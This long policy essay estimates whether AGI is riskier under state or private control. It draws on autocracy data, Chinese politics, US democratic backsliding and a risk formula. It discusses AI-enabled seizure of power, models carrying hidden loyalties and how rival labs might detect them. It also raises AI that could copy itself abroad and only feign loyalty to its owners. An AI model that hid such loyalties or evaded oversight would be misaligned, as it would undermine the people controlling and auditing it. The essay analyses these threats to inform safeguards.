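Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism" and sums it up with the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state provides resources including power stations, data centres, chips and universities. Since 2022, for example, a national programme has moved computing work from the crowded east to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. Private and state-owned companies compete to use these resources.

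Chinese AI companies do compete with each other. According to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. The labs also offer millions to hire each other's researchers. Lin argues that market forces have driven China's progress in AI as much as state direction has, and that Beijing cannot fully control the results.

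More than thirty provincial governments add to the disorder by backing their own AI companies, often against national priorities. Anhui's AI plan lists competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. Xi complained in July 2025, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Beijing has since tried to regain some control, and the national plan for 2026 to 2030 centralises decisions about where to build data centres (Osaji, 2026, *China Is Running a Different AI Race*).

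These rivalries make it harder for Beijing to carry out an industrial plan, but they do not give anyone the power to resist it on a political question. Beijing manages the competition and can cut off any competitor's access to what it needs to operate.

### Open models

Open-weight models spread capability further than competition does, because not even a government can recall the copies. People abroad can keep using a Chinese model even if the Chinese government later turns against open release, and they can examine it for censorship or hidden behaviour.

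Inside China, open-weight models give citizens much less power than one might expect. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks dissidents are unlikely to use them to threaten Party rule. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and developers train some political discipline into them before release. Anyone who used one to organise protests would still have to reach people through platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write. Webster suggests the government tolerates open models partly because it is confident of this control. The models also bring Chinese technology into businesses around the world and put pressure on American companies' prices.

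Beijing could stop the releases whenever it wanted to. In July 2026, officials discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models at meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

After China proposed its AI export controls in October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). The account also said the rules would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data". So labs can still publish models, but they would be least likely to get permission to publish an AGI.

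### What would survive AGI

AGI would probably weaken firms' ability to bargain with governments over jobs and taxes. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work and taxes, and that they will need these less as AI replaces human labour. In an early, small example, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. A government with AGI could still need electricity, chips and factories, but it would have much less to fear from business owners who stopped hiring.

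Competition between AI labs would not restrain a ruler who can command all of them, and it could make a willing lab easier to find. Suppose a ruler wants a model that will identify disloyal officers, and each lab able to build it has a 50% chance of refusing. With only one such lab, the ruler has a 50% chance of failing, but with five that decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is about 3%.

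Having more labs makes a secret loyalty in a model easier to detect. If four rival labs each had an independent 30% chance of finding one in a fifth lab's model, at least one would find it 76% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because labs that hire the same researchers and copy each other's methods tend to miss the same things. A state project could also set up competing teams, but if they all reported to one director, the director could choose who tested what.

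A Chinese lab that found a secret loyalty in a model would report it to the authorities. The authorities would act if the model served a rebellious official or a lab's founder, but not if they had ordered the loyalty themselves. Several labs would therefore protect the ruler from a plot much better than they would protect the public from the ruler. The public would still benefit somewhat if the plotter would have been worse than the current ruler.

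Staff could delay the work only while it still needed them. An engineer can pretend that a training run has failed or quietly warn a colleague, but a lab that has automated its research no longer depends on that engineer. Even before then, delay would help only if someone else could use the time, such as by organising opposition within the government.

The best reason to keep private labs is that a state monopoly would be hard to reverse. China took over nearly all its private industry by 1956 and did not legalise larger private companies again until 1988. It changed course largely because the planned economy had left the country poor. A state monopoly on AGI might make the country rich, and then later leaders would not have that reason to break it up. If separate labs still existed, with their own staff, computers and models, reformers who came to power could build on them.

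To preserve the useful part of private ownership in an autocracy, keeping the labs separate matters more than who holds the shares. It would help if they had separate data centres, tested each other's models and kept publishing research. A ruler might agree to this out of fear of a coup. It is unrealistic to expect rich founders to stand up to the government or price wars to keep it in check.

### What this implies for the state risk and firm risk

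The formula so far uses one value of S for any state that controls AGI. If private labs leave behind something that later reformers can use, S should be slightly lower when the state takes over one lab and leaves the others separate than when it runs a monopoly. Suppose leaving the others separate would prevent 5% of the cases in which rulers with a monopoly would entrench themselves. In the invented autocracy, S would then be 57% instead of 60%.

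With a q of 0.9 and an F of 30%, the total risk under private control would be 0.9 × 57% + 0.1 × 30%, or 54.3%. That is 5.7 percentage points below the risk from a state monopoly, compared with 3 points if S were the same in both cases. The small change in S nearly doubles the advantage of private control because the state would take over most private AGIs.

But an F of 30% is probably too low for a lab that remains independent only because it is useful to the rulers. Companies that sell surveillance systems to the police might help entrench the government without being ordered to. If F were 50%, the advantage would shrink from 5.7 points to 3.7. It would shrink to 1 point if the state also merged all the labs after taking over the first, because reformers would then have nothing left to use.

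## How personal, party, military and royal rule differ as holders of AGI

In China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies, the state would probably end up controlling AGI even if a private firm built it. The danger then depends mostly on whether a party leadership, one person, a group of generals or a royal family controls the state. Each type of ruler depends on different supporters, and AGI could make many of them unnecessary.

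### Four types of autocracy

V-Dem puts China and the United Arab Emirates in the same class because neither holds competitive elections. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) instead classifies autocracies by which group controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. Its dataset covers 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people.

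| Type | Who is in control | Typical length | What followed its fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party rule | A ruling party that can sometimes restrain its leader | Two decades or more | Usually another autocracy, but democracy about two times in three after 1990 |
| Personal rule | One leader whom neither a party nor the army can restrain | 8 years | Usually another autocracy, but democracy about half the time after 1990 |
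| Military rule | Officers who consult and restrain each other | 8 years | Democracy more often than another autocracy |
| Royal rule | A ruling family | Two decades or more | Democracy in only one country out of eight |

The dataset also includes hybrids and a few rarer types. A general who rules alone counts as a personal ruler. Idi Amin of Uganda is an example, because he excluded most of the army from decisions.

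A regime can outlast its leader. About half of these dictatorships survived the fall of a dictator, and fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes led to democracy. Each year, 16% to 20% of military rulers lost office, while about 13% of military regimes ended. For monarchies, the rates were about 5% and 2%. Under personal rule, the two rates were nearly the same because the regime seldom survived without its ruler.

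Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force (a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion) became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. Force ended more than 80% of personal regimes. Geddes and colleagues warn that these are simple comparisons, and that a country's wealth or social structure might explain part of the pattern.

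### Why rulers need supporters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow explain a ruler's behaviour by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both are large in a democracy and small in a monarchy, while a one-party state has a large selectorate and a small winning coalition.

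A simplified calculation shows why a ruler keeps more money with a smaller coalition. Suppose the ruler has an amount of money R and needs W supporters, chosen from N people. A challenger could offer each member of a new coalition up to R/W, but a supporter who switched sides would have only a W/N chance of joining it. Switching is therefore worth up to R/W × W/N, or R/N, on average. To keep W supporters loyal, the ruler must pay them slightly more than W × R/N in total.

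If the ruler has $10 billion and needs 1,000 supporters out of 100,000 possible ones, each supporter costs about $100,000. The total is then about $100 million. If AI reduced the number needed to 10, the total would fall to about $1 million. This version leaves out public services and supporters' hopes of future rewards, which the full theory includes.

Geddes and colleagues agree that rulers need a coalition, but argue that its size doesn't fully explain how rulers behave. A junta leader and a military strongman might have coalitions of the same size, but only the junta leader has to listen to fellow officers.

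Milan Svolik points out in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that no independent court can enforce a power-sharing bargain between a dictator and his allies. The allies' only real protection is the threat to remove him. If they fail to use it, he may gradually become too strong to challenge.

Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of removal was clear. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count leaves out natural deaths, hereditary successions and votes by ruling bodies, so the 68% figure does not apply to all dictators.

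Of the 303 dictators, 267 (88%) fell because insiders turned on them, the public rose up, or the public pressed for change. AI loyal to the ruler could prevent these kinds of removal.

### How AI could replace those supporters

Suppose a ruler has AI systems that obey no one else. The ruler could replace human supporters in four steps:

1. **Officials:** AI takes over records, payments and the drafting of orders. Fewer people know the ruler's plans, and a strike in the ministries no longer stops the government.
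2. **Police:** AI analyses messages and movements, including those of ministers and generals. Plotters find it harder to contact each other without the ruler noticing.
3. **Soldiers:** Drones and robots guard the palace and disperse crowds. Plotters have fewer troops to command, and protesters have fewer soldiers to win over.
4. **Workers:** AGI runs much of the economy, so the ruler can survive strikes and needs less tax from wages.

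The third step would remove the check that brought down Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania in 1989. The army stopped using force against protesters, and Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days. A military court then had him executed.

With obedient machines, a dictator could also have a strong army without giving generals bargaining power. Svolik notes that soldiers strong enough to defeat a popular revolt can also overthrow the government, so they can demand money and influence. Tunisia's former president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept the army small for this reason.

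The fourth step would weaken the leverage that citizens have over the ruler through their work and taxes. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which a country's military strength also no longer depends on its population.

Even partial automation could make it much less likely that anyone refuses an illegal order. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of five groups, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If obedient AI replaces four of the groups, the chance falls to 10%.

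Supporters may foresee this and act while they still can. Purges sometimes provoke coups for the same reason. But Svolik's analysis suggests they might wait too long, because rebellion is dangerous and each step towards sole control may look too small to justify it. Generals might even welcome the first military robots because the robots save soldiers' lives.

A ruler who succeeds may face little pressure to share power later. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the public is the greater threat and tighten their control when insiders are. A ruler safe from both would have no such reason to liberalise.

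### What each type would lose

AGI would probably remove the most internal checks under military rule. Officers can restrain a junta's leader because they command troops. In 1982, Argentina's generals forced out President Leopoldo Galtieri within days of defeat in the Falklands War. If Galtieri had personally controlled an automated army, the generals would have had much less power to remove him, and the junta could have become a personal dictatorship. The army, navy and air force could prevent this by each holding part of the controls. No country with a frontier lab is under military rule, so this case matters mainly if officers seize power in a country that has AGI.

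A ruling party has more people with a reason to oppose sole command. After Stalin died in 1953, the other Soviet leaders feared Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security police, and had army officers arrest him. They removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 without violence. Party leaders might insist that several of them approve any change to an AGI's instructions. Svolik's work suggests they could enforce such a rule only while they could still remove the leader, so they would need to agree on it before AI replaced the soldiers and police.

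A ruling party might not have long to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could speed up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. China's Communist Party holds a congress only every five years. A small group of leaders can meet much more often, but one person can dominate it more easily.

Joint command would do more to protect party leaders from each other than to protect the public. But the party could still change course, as the Chinese Communist Party did after Mao's death. An AGI that obeyed only Mao's chosen successor might have prevented that.

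Members of a ruling family may both hold public office and run the companies that supply the state, as Sheikh Tahnoon does in Abu Dhabi. In such cases, the difference between state and private control may mean little. Gulf rulers also get much of their money from oil and gas and rely heavily on foreign workers, so they already need less from their own citizens than most governments do.

Relatives are often the main check on a monarch. Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964 and put his brother Faisal on the throne. That check seems weaker since 2017, when Mohammed bin Salman replaced a cousin as crown prince and, several months later, the authorities detained princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. If a crown prince controlled AGI, relatives who no longer commanded soldiers or ministries would find it hard to remove him.

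A personal ruler faces the fewest obstacles to taking sole command, having already weakened the party, army or family that might object. AGI therefore removes fewer formal checks than it would under other regimes. But the ruler still needs people to carry out orders. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent a column towards Moscow in June 2023, few army units tried to stop it. An automated force loyal to President Vladimir Putin might have attacked at once.

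Personal rulers also have more to fear from losing office. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of them went into exile, went to prison or died violently afterwards, compared with 37% of leaders under party rule. This gives personal rulers a strong reason to use AGI to stay in power. AGI could also make their regimes last longer by carrying out the ruler's succession plan when no strong party or army exists to do it.

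### China between party and personal rule

China once seemed to show how a party could restrain its leader. After Deng Xiaoping's reforms, the president and premier could serve no more than two five-year terms, and informal rules set similar limits for senior Party posts. Svolik argues that the system worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because neither was much stronger than his rivals. It had not restrained Mao or Deng, who had far more authority than their colleagues.

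Xi Jinping has since removed much of that restraint. In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit, with only two votes against, and in October 2022 Xi began a third term as Party leader. He is widely expected to seek a fourth at the next congress, in the second half of 2027 (Loo, 2026, *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). That would keep him in office until 2032, when he will be 79. He has no obvious successor (Infobae, 2026, *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada*).

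The military purges are even stronger evidence of personal rule. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who headed the Joint Staff Department. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, this left only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts 101 confirmed or possible purges of senior officers since 2022, including 41 of the 47 officers who held the top rank in 2022 or reached it later. The possible purges include officers who had only missed important events.

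The Party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in September. Investigators accused them of disloyalty, taking bribes and forming "self-serving cliques", according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the charges, but a leader worried about cliques would have an obvious reason to want AI soldiers that cannot form them.

Civilian leaders have also been purged. In October the Party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people. Only 162 of its full members attended that meeting, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The Party had elected 205 in 2022. The next month Chen Jining, the Party chief of Shanghai, came under investigation. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, suggest that Xi may be removing possible challengers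 before the congress, but stress that no outsider knows the reason.

Some parts of party rule survive. The Politburo approved the report on Zhang and Liu, the Central Committee still meets, and the last general on the military commission joined the Politburo in October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). But there is no public sign that the Politburo or the Central Committee has recently refused Xi anything important. Xi also chairs the Party commission that directs the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI companies.

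Xi's purges of generals can also suggest weakness, since a leader with complete control should not need to keep removing them. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders notes that many analysts assume the army and the Party have a tacit bargain. If Xi still has to bargain with officers, they remain a check on him that AGI could remove.

China therefore seems closer to personal rule than to the collective leadership Svolik described, but the Party could still regain power under a weaker successor. Such changes are common enough that Geddes, Wright and Frantz later built a yearly measure of how personal a regime is, available through the *Autocratic Regime Data Set* project page.

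### Why AI might not make rulers safer

Autocrats may distrust systems they cannot inspect. A model could be secretly loyal to its developer, a foreign government or a rival minister. A ruler who had removed human soldiers would have no one to call on if the model acted against the regime. One reader's reply to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups argues that a person who seizes power with AI must trust it while giving up the people who might have controlled it. A cautious ruler might therefore keep a human palace guard or buy AI from competing suppliers. But Xi's purges suggest that a ruler may distrust generals just as much, and could decide that AI is the smaller risk.

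The engineers who build and maintain the systems might also become a new group of supporters the ruler can't do without. In the earlier calculation, the ruler needed 10 supporters out of 100,000 possible ones and could keep them for $1 million in total. If only 20 engineers had the necessary skills, the 10 would cost about $500 million each, or $5 billion in total, which is half of the ruler's money. They could also threaten to stop working or to change the model.

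That would give a few engineers great power, but it would not necessarily help the public. Their power might also last only until the system could maintain itself and others could verify that it was still loyal.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. "A-legality" means that autonomous AI acts outside the categories of legal and illegal, because the law cannot hold it responsible. A state cannot frighten an AI agent with prison, and the agent can copy itself, move abroad, and only imitate loyalty to a nation or party. Veitch adds that automation will put many citizens out of work, which is dangerous for a government whose legitimacy depends on economic growth.

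This is a good argument against assuming that AI will obey its owner. But a ruler needs fear and loyalty mainly because people can decide to disobey. If developers could make an AGI follow orders reliably, the ruler would need neither. If they could not, the ruler might lose power to the AI, which would be no safer for the public. Unemployed citizens could still rebel, but they would be less likely to succeed against an army that never refused to fire.

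### Ranking the types by state risk

The earlier examples put the state risk, S, at 60% for an autocracy. The figures below adjust that estimate for each of the four types, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Type | S | Main reason | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rule | 70% | No one can easily refuse the ruler sole command | The ruler distrusts AI and keeps human forces |
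| Royal rule | 65% | The family controls both wealth and office | Relatives insist on sharing control |
| Military rule | 60% | AI could replace the officers who restrain the leader | The armed services divide the controls |
| Party rule | 55% | Several leaders have reason to oppose sole command | The party sets up joint command early |

The evidence that personal rule is riskier than party rule is stronger than the evidence for the order of military and royal rule, which fall between them. Even the ranking of personal above party rule depends on how AI would change what a ruler needs, because all the historical data predate this technology. Royal and party regimes have lasted much longer than personal ones, so if AGI made every regime more durable in the same proportion, royal and party rule could be the most dangerous.

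An S of about 65% seems reasonable for China under Xi. With a takeover chance of 90% and a firm risk of 30%, the total risk would be 61.5% under private control and 65% under state control, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. Under a collective leadership with an S of 55%, the totals would be 52.5% and 55%. Returning to shared leadership before AGI arrived would therefore reduce the risk by about 10 points, nearly three times as much as choosing a private lab under Xi.

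## How to judge state control when a democracy is eroding

A government that builds an AGI may not be the one that uses it. A state project begun under a lawful president would pass to the next president, along with its staff, its data centres and the power to retrain the model. Anyone who trusts today's government with AGI therefore has to trust later governments too. That is harder in a country with democratic backsliding, where an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press and the legislature.

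### How elected governments weaken democracy

Backsliding governments usually keep holding elections but weaken whatever limits their power between elections. Nord and colleagues found that among the 44 countries becoming less democratic at the end of 2025, media censorship had worsened in 32 and repression of civil society groups in 30. About half had weakened checks and balances or undermined elections. These counts don't show the order in which governments use the tactics, but V-Dem's researchers say checks and balances are among the first targets. Viktor Orbán took office in Hungary in 2010, and V-Dem did not class the country as an autocracy until 2018.

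This sequence is a problem for a state AGI project. Its safeguards would depend on legislators who ask questions and journalists who publish leaks, and a government could weaken both groups years before it lost the ability to win a fair election.

Many democracies that start to erode do not recover. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54%), including Georgia and Mexico, have since become autocracies. This share is not a forecast for any one country. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only this year or last and have had little time to become autocracies. The list also leaves out countries that have turned around, such as Poland and Brazil, where voters replaced the government before democracy broke down.

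The American decline was unusually fast. The country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its world rank dropped from 20th to 51st in 2025 alone. A similar fall took more than four years in Hungary under Orbán, eight years in Serbia and about a decade in India and Türkiye. The score for legislative limits on the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while the score for judicial limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues argue that Congress gave up much of its control over spending and its oversight of officials. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters.

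### The dispute over measurement

Trump's supporters see many of the same events differently. They argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so dismissing officials who resist him makes the government more answerable to voters. V-Dem's report calls the strong form of this theory fringe, but several Supreme Court justices accept much of it.

Political scientists also disagree about whether expert ratings can detect backsliding. V-Dem usually asks five to ten experts each question, and its statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher or more lenient than others. But the model assumes that experts' standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng point out in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that if alarming news made all the experts more pessimistic at once, scores would fall even if democracy had not declined.

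Little and Meng therefore looked for evidence that depends less on judgement. If leaders around the world were undermining democracy, ruling parties should lose elections less often, but they had lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders seriously tried to evade term limits in 60 of the 234 cases where those limits applied, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail rose, while the number murdered for their work fell after about 2008. Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have become less democratic, and that leaders elsewhere may use methods too subtle to show up in these data. They think people who claim a global decline should have to prove it.

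Some of V-Dem's own researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism among their experts and found none. They added that counting also requires judgement, for example in deciding whether a winning candidate belonged to the ruling party. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two methods in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* by using observable facts to predict the expert scores. They found some decline, but it began later and was smaller than some of the original ratings suggested. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, by the philosopher Crasnow (2025), distinguishes three aspects of objectivity, so a measure could be objective in one respect and not in another. Little and Meng answered in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they had wanted to provoke a debate, not to settle how democracy had changed.

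This dispute is mostly about global averages up to 2020 or 2021, so it cannot show whether V-Dem's experts are right about the United States in 2025. Election results would not settle that either. The president's party lost the White House in both 2020 and 2024, which looks healthy on Little and Meng's main measure, but for AGI, limits on the president between elections matter at least as much, and those are hard to measure without expert judgement. Some of the evidence is easy to check, such as Trump's dismissal of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs, at 17 or more agencies, but how much damage that did is a matter of judgement.

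### Adding a future government to the formula

The original formula uses one state risk (S) and one takeover chance (q). For an eroding democracy, it helps to use separate values for an abusive government (b) and a lawful one (g). Let r be the chance that an abusive government is in power when AGI arrives or at some later time when it could still take control. If the chance of a private firm capturing a state AGI is zero, then:

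Private minus state = r(1 − q_b)(F − S_b) + (1 − r)(1 − q_g)(F − S_g)

As before, a positive result means that private control is riskier. Even a small yearly danger can make r large. If a country had a 5% chance each year of coming under an abusive government, the chance of this happening within seven years would be about 30%.

In an invented example, r is 0.3 and the firm risk (F) is 0.15. The state risk is 0.5 under an abusive government and 0.05 under a lawful one, and a lawful government has a 0.1 chance of taking over a private AGI.

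| Chance that an abusive government takes over (q_b) | Risk under private control | Risk under state control | Private minus state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2375 | 0.185 | +0.0525 |
| 0.4 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.164 | 0.185 | −0.021 |

If the abusive government would almost certainly take the AGI anyway, private control is riskier by about 5 percentage points, because it offers little protection under that government and adds the danger from a chief executive under a lawful one. If the firm could usually hold out, private control is safer by about 2 points. A private firm protects the public only if it can resist the abusive government, and its ability to refuse a lawful one is little evidence that it can.

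Putting averages into the original formula can give the wrong answer. In the first row of the table, the average state risk is 0.185 and the average takeover chance is 0.34. With those values the formula gives about −0.023, which wrongly suggests that private control is safer. The error arises because averaging ignores that the government most likely to misuse AGI is also the most likely to seize it.

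The formula is the same whichever party a person fears. A Republican worried about a future Democratic president and a Democrat worried about a Republican one would both need to estimate r and q_b. They would also have to accept that any power they give to a president they trust will probably pass later to a president they distrust.

### Government shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, calling this a "partnership in this revolution". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument days earlier, and that many of Trump's supporters had become hostile to AI companies. Trump's stated reason is that ordinary Americans should share in the industry's success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

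OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have welcomed the idea. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a *Financial Times* report that Altman proposed giving a public fund a 5% stake in each leading AI company. In a company worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $145 for each American.

In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs but said of taking shares in them, "I might." He cited the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

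*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the concern that the government would have a conflict of interest. A government that owned AI shares would lose money if it enforced a costly safety rule, and might favour the companies it owned over their rivals. Supporters could answer that a public fund with its own managers would reduce this problem, though the president might still choose the managers.

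The government's control over a company depends more on the rights attached to its shares than on how many it holds. The government agreed to have no board seat at Intel and to vote with Intel's board on most matters, but the golden share it obtained in US Steel in 2025 gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad. A stake in an AI lab like the one in Intel would barely raise the chance of a takeover. A golden share could raise it considerably, and later presidents would inherit the veto without having to overcome the lab's resistance.

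### The Super Intelligence Force and oversight bills

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, will lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

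According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. A small group of senior officials could also respond to a dangerous model faster than several agencies working separately. But all four officials belong to the administration, and being consulted does not give outsiders the power to block a decision. Clayton's intelligence work is also largely secret. The task force has no known power over how labs train their models, so its creation alone does not show that the state has gained effective control. However, it gives a future president an existing group of officials who know the labs well.

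Trump opposes broader regulation because he thinks it could put companies out of business. Some members of both parties disagree. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, one of several proposals for federal oversight. The bill would require developers to submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. Congress has not passed the bill.

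The argument for such a law is that companies should not be the only judges of whether their products are safe. Testing could also uncover a secret loyalty that a chief executive had built into a model, which would lower F. But the president can dismiss the energy secretary, so an abusive president could use the same programme to learn about an AGI early and demand access to it. That would raise q_b. An evaluator that also reported to both parties in Congress would keep most of the safety benefit and be harder to misuse.

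### The companies' own political influence

AI companies and their leaders also try to influence who governs them. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It supports candidates from both parties who want light regulation. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour stronger rules. Sums this large give a few companies unusual influence over the laws they must follow, though donors on both sides say they are defending good policy.

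Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent more than $250 million to help Trump and other Republicans win in 2024, then led the government's cost-cutting effort for about four months. After he left, the two men quarrelled and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Musk's access suggests that the capture chance (c) is above zero in the United States. The quarrel suggests that it is still low, because the president could threaten Musk's business more easily than Musk could threaten the presidency.

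### Which safeguards would last

Safeguards that depend on the president's consent are weakest when the president is eroding democracy, which is when the country needs them most. The table shows how a determined president could get around several of them.

| Safeguard | How a president could remove or avoid it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Executive orders and task forces | Sign a new order | A law that sets the same limits |
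| Auditors inside the executive | Dismiss them | Auditors whom the legislature appoints and pays |
| Access for legislators | Ignore their requests while a friendly majority looks away | A separate right of access for the minority party |
| Several suppliers | Drop any supplier that refuses | Systems that need two suppliers' models to agree |
| AI that follows the law | Order engineers to retrain it | Outside approval for any change to the model |
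| A time limit on the state project | Persuade the legislature to renew it | A requirement for support from both parties |

Shared legislative access means members of Congress from both parties can inspect a state AGI and use one as capable as the president's. This would help them spot illegal plans and would stop the president from having exclusive access to the best strategic advice. But the right to inspect is weak when the majority party does not want to use it. V-Dem's experts rated congressional oversight of the executive at 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 and 1.4 in 2025. Legislators would be safer with their own technical staff and a copy of the model on servers that Congress controls.

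Buying AI from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to put a secret loyalty into the whole army. It does less to stop a president, who, like an autocrat choosing among rival labs, needs only one supplier willing to obey. Requiring two suppliers' models to agree before an order is carried out is safer. If each model has an independent 50% chance of refusing an illegal order, there is a 75% chance that at least one refuses and blocks it. Using several suppliers can also make it unclear who is responsible. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems can escape oversight because many organisations share responsibility, and that centralised systems can escape it because security agencies face little formal scrutiny.

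*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal orders, especially when the agents work for the government. This could replace some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide when they refuse such orders. It is harder to do when an order's legality is unclear. If a president declared an emergency, as in South Korea in 2024, the AI would have to decide within minutes what a court might not decide for months. A president who controlled the legislature could also change the law first to make the orders legal.

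Even a well-designed law-following AI is only as secure as the rules for retraining it. One approach would be to give each version of the model a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Military hardware could then be designed to run a version only if, for example, three of five approvers had signed its fingerprint. The approvers might include a court, both parties in Congress and an independent auditor. A president with soldiers at the data centre could eventually replace the hardware, but this would take time and be hard to hide, giving others a chance to respond.

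Time limits on a state AGI project help because the project ends if Congress can't agree to renew it. If its authority and funding expire every two years, an abusive president needs enough support to renew them. Without a time limit, the president needs only enough allies to block a vote to stop the project. This protection works only if the AGI also stops running when its authority ends, since a president could otherwise ignore the deadline.

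Without real enforcement, all these protections could become what Sania and colleagues call symbolic safeguards, procedures that officials can exploit to appear accountable. A useful test is to ask who would physically stop a president from breaking a rule, and whether the president could dismiss that person.

### Figures for the United States

Recent American experience suggests that an organisation's chance of resisting an abusive government is moderate. When Trump issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents, some firms settled, but federal judges ruled for all four that sued. Several universities settled with the administration to get their funding back. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and won in one court but lost in another. A government would want an AGI much more than anything these organisations had.

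The earlier range for the American takeover chance was about 0.4 to 0.65. Suppose the lower figure applies to a lawful government and the higher one to an abusive government, while the other risks stay as in the invented example. The result then depends on how likely an abusive government seems:

| Chance of an abusive government (r) | Private minus state | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +4.2 points | State control |
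| 0.3 | +0.5 points | Almost equal |
| 0.5 | −3.1 points | Private control |

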